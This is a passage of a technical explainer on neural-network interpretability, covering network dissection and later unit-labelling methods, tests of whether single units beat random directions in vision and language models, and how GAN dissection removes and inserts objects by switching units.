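Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of several standard designs. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The number of units in this layer varies by design, and when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units added many detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

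Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. This makes sense because a scene consists of many objects, and detecting a bed or a stove helps to tell a bedroom from a kitchen.

Networks trained without human labels, on substitute tasks such as reassembling a cut-up picture or predicting the sound that goes with a picture, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since it never received colour as input. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network to write captions, many object detectors emerged. Category labels are therefore not essential for object detectors to emerge, as long as the task depends on objects.

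Zhou and colleagues also followed single units through training. Two units that ended up detecting cars and airplanes had first detected roads. When they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. For most of the units that changed, the old and new concepts looked somewhat alike, most often in shape or texture. The dog unit may always have responded to white, ragged patches, and "white dog" was the best available label while the training images were full of dogs.

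### The airplane unit

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a revised method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They kept the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. They also replaced the human outlines with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a concept, and this extended the list to 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

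Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training data had no such label. Five of the scene labels were related to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Detecting an airplane helps to recognise these places, though not every picture of them contains one.

The unit's 85.6% balanced accuracy on ImageNet comes from applying a threshold to its highest activation anywhere in the picture. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of airplane pictures above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it. The two rates count equally even though only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If both rates were 85.6%, then among a million pictures spread evenly over the classes, 1,712 airplane pictures would exceed the threshold, along with about 144,000 others. Nearly 99% of the pictures above the threshold would contain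 no airplane.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, criticize the term "object detector". They studied a unit in AlexNet for which 59 of the 60 most activating pictures showed monarch butterflies. The unit was clearly a butterfly detector by the standard of 2014, but those 59 pictures were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures, and 72 of the others did not activate it at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most monarchs, almost all the pictures above it showed something else.

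Gale and colleagues then took the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. Bus pictures activated these units more on average than other pictures did, but none of the units met the 2014 standard that 75% of pictures fit the concept. They sorted pictures by ImageNet class, so a bus in the background of a picture from another class would have counted as an error, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

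They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology, but their figures show that one such unit could not recognise buses or butterflies by itself. A dissection label supports only the weaker claim that the unit supplies useful evidence, which later layers can combine with evidence from other units.

### What a dissection label can miss

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. Worse, a unit can score well for the wrong concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used hand-labelled pictures of everyday scenes to examine a network that identifies bird species. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That score is far higher than the airplane unit's, but the match doesn't explain how the network tells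 birds apart.

The method also ignores the weakest 99.5% of each unit's activations. Several successors to *Network Dissection* test whether these are only noise by dividing activations into ranges. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that suppressing the lower ranges changed a network's predictions about as much as suppressing the highest. The lowest range seems less informative, because its labels were mostly combinations such as "sky or blue" that most units shared.

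Freiesleben adds that few units match any concept and that, even in ResNet, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". Coverage is low partly because each unit gets only one label, so the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer could match at most 28% of 1,825 concepts, even if each unit matched a different one. Classifying scenes also doesn't require most of the concepts. Unmatched units may still be meaningful, since people found a convincing description for 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The 37 airplane units are harder to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own unit.

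Freiesleben also objects that a unit can match a concept without playing that concept's role in the network's prediction. A better label would not answer this objection, because it would still record only a correlation between the unit and the concept.

### Labels without a fixed list

An early extension of the method kept Broden's list but combined its entries, so that a unit could be labeled "cat or dog". According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a later method uses weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Combinations help describe units that respond to several things, but they cannot add words missing from the list.

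*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a free description of each unit. Its developers first showed people the 15 pictures that most activated a unit, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three answers for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. From these they trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to give description *d* for a set of regions *E*, and another to estimate how likely *d* is for any unit at all. MILAN looks for a description with a high value of

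log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*), with λ = 0.2.

The second term penalises phrases that would describe almost any unit. One unit fired on grass near animals but not on grass alone, and no single word on Broden's list could express that distinction.

For networks left out of MILAN's training data, its descriptions were closer to people's than network dissection's labels were. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and network dissection 0.24 for similarity to people's wording. MILAN could also make bad mistakes about unfamiliar things, and once described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

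Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting descriptions altogether. They relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors. CLIP's training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption similar. The method has three steps:

1. Compute how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture in an unlabelled collection, as the product of their CLIP vectors.
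2. Record the unit's average activation on each picture.
3. Choose the word that best fits the pictures on which the unit is most active, with a penalty for words that fit many units.

Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of a network, where each unit stands for a known class, so the correct label is certain. When both methods chose from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of a scene classifier's units correctly, compared with 44% for network dissection. On hidden units, which have no certain label, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 chosen at random.

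The method can name things that none of the pictures show. Using a collection without birds, it gave the right species for 22 of 59 bird units, including two heron units that it identified from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the units and the word "heron" both matched secondary features of those pictures, such as water or a long neck. The tradeoff is that averaging a feature map discards the location of the activity, which network dissection relies on.

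A word list of any length can lack the right phrase. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for it. The search starts from ten ImageNet class names, five of which suit the unit well. In each round, the language model is given the scores and proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that covers the best three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label. For one unit, the search began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, the final label was a new concept from the language model for 25% of units.

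*CoSy* (2024) benchmarks such labels by generating pictures of the labelled concept and calculating, among other measures, the probability that one of them activates the unit more than a control picture does. LINE averaged 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison favours LINE because its search uses the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE scored lower but still beat the other methods. In a test on real pictures, Zaigrajew and colleagues correlated each unit's activation with how well its label fitted the picture. LINE came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. Low correlations are expected when most pictures are unrelated to the label, but a label that accounts for a unit's highest activations evidently accounts for little of its activity across a whole collection.

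MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and LINE largely solve the fixed-list problem but still label a unit by what activates it most. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, addressed the other problem by dividing each unit's activations into several ranges and labelling each one separately. Their method still needed pictures outlined by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin removed that requirement in 2025 with a segmentation network that can look for any concept a user types in.

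They compared the two kinds of outline on 512 units of a scene classifier, using five ranges of activation. For the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the network's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. For the lowest range, the averages were higher, at 0.212 and 0.219 respectively, but this does not mean the labels were better, because the search tends to return a default such as "building" or "person" when nothing fits. For the bird classifier, where no suitable human outlines existed, 100 participants rated the relevance of the new labels at 4.30 out of 5. Labels based on the hand-outlined everyday scenes scored 1.51.

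The source of the outlines still affects the names. In the highest range, the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object, but the segmentation network also mislabeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Some units responded to patterns that neither version's concepts covered. A user who notices such a gap can close it by adding the missing concept and rerunning the search. One unit had the label "trade name" until La Rosa and Gilpin added shops and shop windows to the list. The search then included the new concepts, and the IoU rose.

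## Are single units easier to interpret than random directions?

Network dissection names a unit after the labelled concept that fits it best, but it could name any other direction in the layer the same way. If most directions match some concept, a "tree unit" is no more special than a random combination of the layer's units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) gave evidence for this four years before network dissection. It compared the images that most activated single units with those that scored highest along random combinations of units, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs. The two sets of images looked equally coherent.

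They judged coherence by eye, however, and people easily see a theme in a handful of pictures. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents a similar problem in a language model, where single neurons seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern didn't hold on other datasets.

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that interpretable concepts lie along most directions in a layer's activation space, so units seem meaningful only because nearly every direction does. The second is that such directions are unusual, and training aligns concepts with single units. Replacing the unit axes with random ones should leave the number of concept detectors about the same under the first hypothesis and reduce it under the second.

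### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position in a picture, the activations of these units form a vector *f*(*x*). They multiplied it by a random orthogonal matrix *Q* to get 256 new values, *r* = *Q f*(*x*). This rotates the activations without changing any distance between them, because the rows of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each new axis mixes all the old units. The squares of its 256 weights must add up to 1, so the weights are about 1/16 in size.

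Suppose one unit's activation *a* is 1 for a tree and 0 otherwise, and another unit's activation *b* is 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. A tree then gives the values 0.71 and −0.71, and a dog gives 0.71 and 0.71. The first value is the same for both, so it can't be used to distinguish trees from dogs. But the layer retains all the information, because subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 recovers *a*.

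The rotated layer of AlexNet had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations *Q*^α, with α ranging from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of detectors fell gradually as α increased, so directions close to the unit axes keep some interpretability. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the ImageNet version lost fewer, probably because it had fewer to begin with.

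Zhou and colleagues also compared the best single unit for a concept with the best axis of the rotated layer. The single unit usually had the higher IoU. For heads, the top pictures for the rotated axis looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference when they looked at top pictures. *Feature Visualization* (2017) found, in a different network, that random directions often seemed interpretable but less often than units did, which fits both results.

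### Why the rotated network is just as accurate

The lost detectors don't reflect lost information. Let *g* be the part of the network after the rotated layer, so that the network's output is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Bau and colleagues define a new second part, *g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*), which undoes the rotation before doing anything else. Since *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix,

*g*′(*Q f*(*x*)) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

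The two networks give the same answer for every picture, although one has only a fifth as many unique detectors in this layer. We therefore can't use a network's accuracy to judge how interpretable its units are.

A network can also learn from the rotated values without being given *Q*ᵀ. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

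### Why training might favour the unit axes

If the next layer can use rotated activations equally well, it's not obvious why concepts should line up with units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) suggests that they line up because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.

Suppose two units receive the sums 1 and −1, and the nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, giving (1, 0). If a 45-degree clockwise rotation comes first, the sums become 0 and −1.41, and the nonlinearity turns both into zero. The next layer can undo a rotation that comes after the nonlinearity, but not one that comes before it. The unit axes are therefore a privileged basis, and training may align the network's concepts with them.

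Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this explanation by making the nonlinearity act along different axes. One small network had 24 neurons, but its nonlinearity acted along 48 directions, few of which lined up with the neuron axes. Bird swept a cone through the activation space and counted the activation vectors inside it at each angle. After training, the vectors clustered around the new directions (or their opposites) rather than the neuron axes. They did not cluster this way before training.

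This is good evidence that the nonlinearity can determine which axes are special. But Bird trained the networks only to reconstruct small images, and avoided other training choices that might favour particular axes. The clustering also doesn't show that each axis matches a concept people can name.

### The puzzle of batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, made units less interpretable. It subtracts each unit's average over a batch of training examples and divides by the unit's standard deviation. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. The fall probably wasn't due to chance, because networks trained from different starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

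Bau and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training, but they did not test this intuition. Batch normalisation does not fully whiten the activations, because it leaves the correlations between units. The nonlinearity also still acts on each unit separately, so the unit axes remain privileged. ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout and had the largest number of unique detectors of the designs they compared, so the technique doesn't prevent a network from having many detectors. However, ResNet is much deeper than AlexNet, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

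### How strong is the comparison with random directions?

A unit can easily match a concept better than random directions do without being the best match. In the earlier example of a layer that represents "tree" along the direction (0.8, 0.6), unit 1 has an overlap of 0.8 with the concept's direction. If that layer had 256 units, a random direction would typically have an overlap of only about 0.06. Unit 1 would still match trees less well than the direction (0.8, 0.6) itself. The rotation test therefore doesn't show whether units are better than directions chosen to fit a concept, such as trained combinations of units.

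The scoring may also favour single units. Network dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations. If a unit is active at 1% of positions, the top 0.5% contains at least half of its total squared activation. A random mixture of many units tends to have values distributed more like a bell curve, for which the top 0.5% contains only about 4% of the total. A mixture could therefore carry information about a concept in its moderate values, which the score would leave out.

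Bird points out that the method also ignores negative values. In the tree and dog example, a tree gives −0.71 on the second rotated axis, a strong signal that a mask of the highest values would miss. A unit whose activation can't fall below zero has no negative values to ignore. Some of the 80% drop may therefore come from how network dissection scores a direction.

### Do separately trained networks share the same axes?

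Khosla and Williams avoided both the threshold and the concept labels by comparing vision networks with each other. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, two networks trained from different starting weights might learn similar information but divide it among their units differently. Khosla and Williams matched the units of two networks to maximize the average correlation between matched units. They then gradually rotated one network's activations and repeated the matching.

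The correlation was highest for the original units and fell as the rotation increased. This held in early and late layers, for two networks of the same design, for a ResNet and a VGG network, and for networks trained on different image collections. Network dissection's scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why unit axes are special in vision networks. But the test doesn't measure whether people can interpret the shared units, and Khosla and Williams add that most hidden units have no identifiable meaning.

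In a 2025 conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues report that axes are also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason to expect shared axes. They show that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations into the other's, then their privileged axes must match. Real networks often have several units for the same object, so they are probably not minimal. The theory therefore explains a tendency for axes to match better than it explains an exact match.

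*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) argues that principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, are the natural basis for understanding what a network learns, rather than neurons. Chen and Bonner compared the two in a ResNet throughout training. The top components were almost fully developed after one pass through the training images, while some of the lowest were still changing at the end. Neurons showed no clear division into early and late developers. This evidence concerns the order in which directions develop, and a direction that develops early because it accounts for a lot of variation can still mix several concepts.

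### Special axes in language models

Transformers are a useful comparison because no nonlinearity acts separately on each unit of their residual stream, the list of numbers through which layers pass information. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it through full weight matrices, which could absorb any rotation, so in theory the stream's axes should be arbitrary.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the residual stream's coordinates differ from random directions. The paper measured the kurtosis of the stream's values, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and is higher when there are more extreme values. If a model represents its features along random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, it was far higher because a few coordinates had very large values. After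 a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the main causes. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a small language model with a simpler algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, and found no privileged basis in its residual stream. So something other than a nonlinearity can make unit axes special. However, these experiments concern unusually large values, which need not correspond to concepts.

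de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for concepts directly in the residual streams of 12 language models. For each linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, they found the axis whose values correlated with it most strongly. They then measured the correlation on new examples. They did the same with units of other models and with responses in the brains of people reading sentences.

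The original axes did slightly better than random rotations on average for every kind of target. When one model's axes were used to predict another model's units, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For linguistic features, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense. The advantage in predicting another model's units was close to zero before training and grew mostly late in training.

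Unlike Bau and colleagues, de Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation. The rotations they found beat the original axes in all 12 models on every target, usually by a wide margin. For linguistic features, a single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. A residual stream therefore has sets of axes that match these features much better than its own units do.

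Khosla and others report that the unit axes in vision networks are much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that language may require the same units to serve many purposes at once, from word endings to reasoning, but they leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or from the design of current models.

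## How does GAN dissection remove and insert objects?

Comparing units with random directions can show that the unit axes are unusual, but not what the units do. Image generators make a unit's effect easier to test, because a researcher can change the unit and see what happens to the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) looked for units whose activity matched objects in generated pictures, and then set those units by hand. Switching off 20 units removed most of the windows from pictures of conference rooms. In a generator of church pictures, switching on 20 units added doors.

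### From random numbers to a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, researchers discard the discriminator and feed the generator new latent vectors to get new images. The photographs need no labels, so the training data doesn't mark which pixels show a tree or a door.

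Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, which Karras and colleagues introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Training starts with images of 4 by 4 pixels and adds layers to raise the resolution, so the network learns the large-scale structure of a scene before the details. The trained generators turn 512 random numbers into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Bau and colleagues mostly changed units in layer 4, which has 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 feature map. Each position in a map corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image.

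A tree unit in a classifier responds to a tree already in the picture, but a tree unit in a generator becomes active before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting anything. It either helps draw the tree or is merely active alongside the computation that does. The later layers work only from layer 4's activations, so those activations must determine whether a tree appears. The open question was whether a small group of units determines this, with the other units making little difference.

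### Matching units to generated objects

The first phase, dissection, adapts the method that Bau and colleagues had developed for classifiers. Generated images have no human annotations, so a segmentation network outlines the objects in them. It can label 336 classes of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials.

The threshold also changed. The original method kept a fixed share of each unit's highest activations, which made the masks too small to match large or common things well. *GAN Dissection* uses a separate threshold for each pair of unit *u* and class *c*:

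*t* = the value that maximises *I*(*M*, *s*꜀) / *H*(*M*, *s*꜀).

Here *M* is the mask of pixels where the unit's enlarged feature map exceeds *t*, and *s*꜀ is the mask of pixels that the segmentation network labels as *c*. *I* is the information that the two masks share, and *H* is the total information in both. Choosing *t* this way means that a unit for a large object can have a large mask. The score is still the IoU of the two masks, and a match requires an IoU above 0.05 and agreement on more than 75% of pixels.

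One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units in its layer that matched tables or parts of them. Layer 4 of a living room generator had 65 sofa units.

The matches depend strongly on the layer. In the living room generator, the first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Many units matched objects and their parts in layers 4 to 7, while from layer 10 onwards most matches were with materials, edges and colours. Object units are most common near the output in a classifier but in the middle layers in a generator, because a generator's last layers have to produce pixels.

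To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label for 149. In the five failures, people had seen only the 20 images that activated the unit most, while the program had examined 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in those 20 images but was active on ceilings in most of the others. So the labels are reliable where they exist, but people did not agree on a description for about 60% of the units in the layer.

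### The average causal effect

The second phase, intervention, tests whether the matching units affect the image. Let *r* be the layer's activations and *f* the rest of the generator, so that the image is *x* = *f*(*r*). The researcher chooses a set of units *U* and a set of positions *P*. Setting those units to zero at those positions gives an image *x*ₐ, and setting each one to a constant *k* gives an image *x*ᵢ. The constant depends on the unit and the class. For doors, it is the unit's average activation at positions where the generator draws a door, weighted by how much of each position the door covers.

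The average causal effect of the units on class *c* is

δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*꜀(*x*ᵢ)] − E[*s*꜀(*x*ₐ)],

where E is the average over many latent vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues divide *s*꜀ by its average in unaltered images, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

This formula adds the effect of insertion to the effect of removal. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the tested area. If inserting a set of units raises this to 35% and removing it lowers it to 5%, the effect is (35 − 5)/20 = 1.5. A set that raises the share to 50% when inserted but leaves it at 20% when removed has the same effect, (50 − 20)/20 = 1.5. The second set is sufficient for drawing trees but not at all necessary, which can't be seen from the score alone. Bau and colleagues also report the effect of removal by itself, which helps distinguish the two cases.

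### Choosing 20 units out of 512

An object usually depends on several units. For example, the kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 often produces large windows while its window unit, unit 314, is inactive, so removing that unit alone could not remove every window.

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the intervention affects it. At the chosen positions, partial removal and partial insertion replace *r* with

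(1 − α) ⊙ *r* and α ⊙ *k* + (1 − α) ⊙ *r*,

where ⊙ multiplies the values unit by unit. A unit with α = 0 keeps its activation, and a unit with α = 1 goes all the way to zero or to *k*. An optimiser then looks for the weights that minimise

−δ(α → *c*) + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second penalises large weights. The search starts with weights proportional to each unit's IoU for the class. It concentrates on positions where the object is present or would appear if every unit were set to *k*, because other positions, such as a patch of sky when the class is doors, provide little information about the units' effect. Afterwards, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

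GAN Dissection adds the penalty to keep the number of units as small as possible, but an L2 penalty tends to spread weight across overlapping units, as it did in the classifiers for the sentiment neuron. The set is therefore small largely because of the final cut to 20 units, which is a convenient common size rather than a measurement of how many units an object needs.

The 2020 version dropped the optimisation. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU for the object and gave them all full weight. To insert an object, they raised each unit to the level it exceeds at only 1% of positions.

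### Which objects disappear

In the conference room generator, removing 20 of the 512 units in layer 4 erased most of the pixels belonging to people, curtains or windows, with a different set of units for each. The same procedure made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them.

The result also depended on the scene. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units associated with windows from generators trained on five kinds of scene. In some scenes, windows only became smaller or fewer, or were replaced by similar objects such as paintings. Bedroom windows were as hard to remove as conference room chairs. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is difficult to remove when it defines the scene. Photographs of conference rooms nearly always show chairs, so the generator may never have learned to produce such a room without them.

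That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a simpler explanation may be that removing 20 units is too few to erase the chairs. The living room generator had 65 sofa units, so removing 20 would leave 45, and conference room chairs may have similarly many units. Removing 60 or 100 chair units would help to separate the two explanations. If chairs still appeared, that would be better evidence that the generator cannot generate conference rooms without them.

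In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator trained on photographs of churches. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings looked much the same, and where trees had hidden part of a building, walls and windows appeared in their place.

Bau and colleagues thought that the generator had probably computed the hidden parts all along and that removing the tree uncovered them. The other 492 units may indeed hold information about a wall behind the tree, but the later layers might also extend the visible wall into the gap, using the activations at neighbouring positions. One could distinguish these explanations by training a linear probe, before removing the tree, to predict the hidden wall from the activations at the tree's position. Karras and colleagues explain that progressive GANs also rescale the activations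 at each position to a fixed size after every convolutional layer. With the tree units at zero, this rescaling would strengthen any remaining signals, which may help a faint wall become visible.

### Doors in walls but not in the sky

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their *k* values at a single position in the church generator. When the position was on a building, a door often appeared, with a size, orientation, material and style that suited the wall. The 20 units carry something like "door here", but they were set to the same values each time, so the other activations must have determined these details.

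The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree. It worked well at positions such as brick walls and especially existing windows, and it could enlarge an existing door. The 2020 experiments confirmed the pattern by testing every position in 10,000 images.

Bau and colleagues then inserted the door units at a sample of positions and measured how much the activations in each later layer changed, relative to their usual size. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, it was larger for insertions near a building than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes the failed insertions as "vetoed by later layers".

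An ordinary unit can produce this kind of veto. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds a door signal and a wall signal, subtracts 1.2, and replaces negative results with zero. If both signals are 1, its output is 0.8. If the door signal is forced to 1 where there is no wall, and the wall signal is 0, the result is −0.2 and the output is zero. The door units are then sufficient for a door only where there is already a wall, so whether they "cause" doors depends on the context in which they are tested.

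It is also unclear how much the missing doors reveal about what the generator has learned. The generator probably never activated door units at full strength amid sky units during training. The later layers may have learned that doors don't belong in the sky, or they may have no learned response to that combination. Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers suppress the signal.

In *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, from MIT's news office, Bau said that the missing doors reminded him of an "if" statement in a program, and that he went looking for its equivalent in the network. This led to *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which describes how to change a generator's weights instead of its activations. In a kitchen generator, switching on window units also adds reflections to shiny tabletops elsewhere in the picture. Using 15 pairs of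 scenes, each with and without bright windows, Bau and colleagues found a small change to one layer's weights that reversed this relationship, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. At least one such link between objects therefore depends on weights that a researcher can locate and edit, though some other rules resisted editing.

Similar questions arise for diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) measures whether a concept inserted at a given step persists to the final image. The outcome can depend on when the concept is inserted as well as on what surrounds it.

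### Removing the units behind visual defects

GANs sometimes produce obvious defects, called artifacts, such as smeared or transparent walls. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit in layer 4 and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose images showed clear defects. They then set all 20 units to zero.

*GAN Dissection* measures the result with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower score is better. Removing the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. When people compared altered images with the originals, they judged the altered one more realistic in 72.4% of cases, against 49.9% for the random units. *On the Units of GANs* reports different figures for the same kind of test but also shows an improvement, with the FID falling from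 52.87 to 32.11 and a 79.0% preference for the altered images.

The random control shows that the improvement depends on which units one removes. However, the FID figures come from 10,000 images chosen because they activated the artifact units strongly, so the figures measure how much the worst images improved, and the average image would have improved less.

The search can also be automated. For each unit, Bau and colleagues took the 10,000 of 200,000 images that activated it most and computed their FID. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among the 20 that people had picked.

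In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that this automatic version did not always help. One of the units it ranked worst in a church generator was most active on images that looked natural. They trained a classifier to recognise defective images, used a standard method to highlight the areas that influenced its decisions, and looked for units whose active regions overlapped those areas. They also tried weakening such units across several layers instead of setting them to zero in a single layer. The table shows the FID of images with defects before and after each correction.

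| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With defects, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that match the defects removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Matching units weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Without defects, unaltered | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

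Removing the units with the worst FID improved churches and bedrooms but harmed faces, more than removing random units did. Some of the harm may come from removing too many units. Tousi and colleagues give 20% as the general setting for their experiments, which would be about 100 units in a layer of 512. Removing random units also did damage here, though it had not with 20 units.

They also found that several units contribute to each type of defect. In the church generator, both rankings left some of the units responsible for faulty textures out of their top 20, so the fault remained until the researchers removed 15 texture units by hand. Removing more units from the ranked list eventually corrected more of the defects, but also degraded the trees and the church. Even with the best method, human raters judged only about half of the corrected images to be free of defects.

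### Painting with units

These interventions also work as a drawing tool. In the 2020 version by Bau and colleagues, a user picks a concept such as "door" or "dome" and brushes over part of a generated picture. Drawing switches on the 20 units for that concept at the brushed positions, and erasing sets them to zero. The later layers generate the pixels, so a user can replace a steeple with a dome without drawing the dome's outline. The tool has the same limits as the experiments, so brushing a door onto the sky usually does nothing.

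Real photographs are harder to edit because the generator has to reproduce a photograph before a user can change the generator's units. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, first search for layer 4 activations that produce a similar picture. They apply the user's edit to those activations, then train a small extra network to adjust the later layers until everything outside the edited area matches the photograph. This takes less than 30 seconds.

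Removal can be incomplete. In one example, a user tried to delete all the chairs from a room by setting the chair units to zero, but distorted shapes like chair legs remained. Bau and colleagues, who reported the example, say this happened because a generator's internal representations do not separate objects cleanly.

### How close a set of units is to a direction

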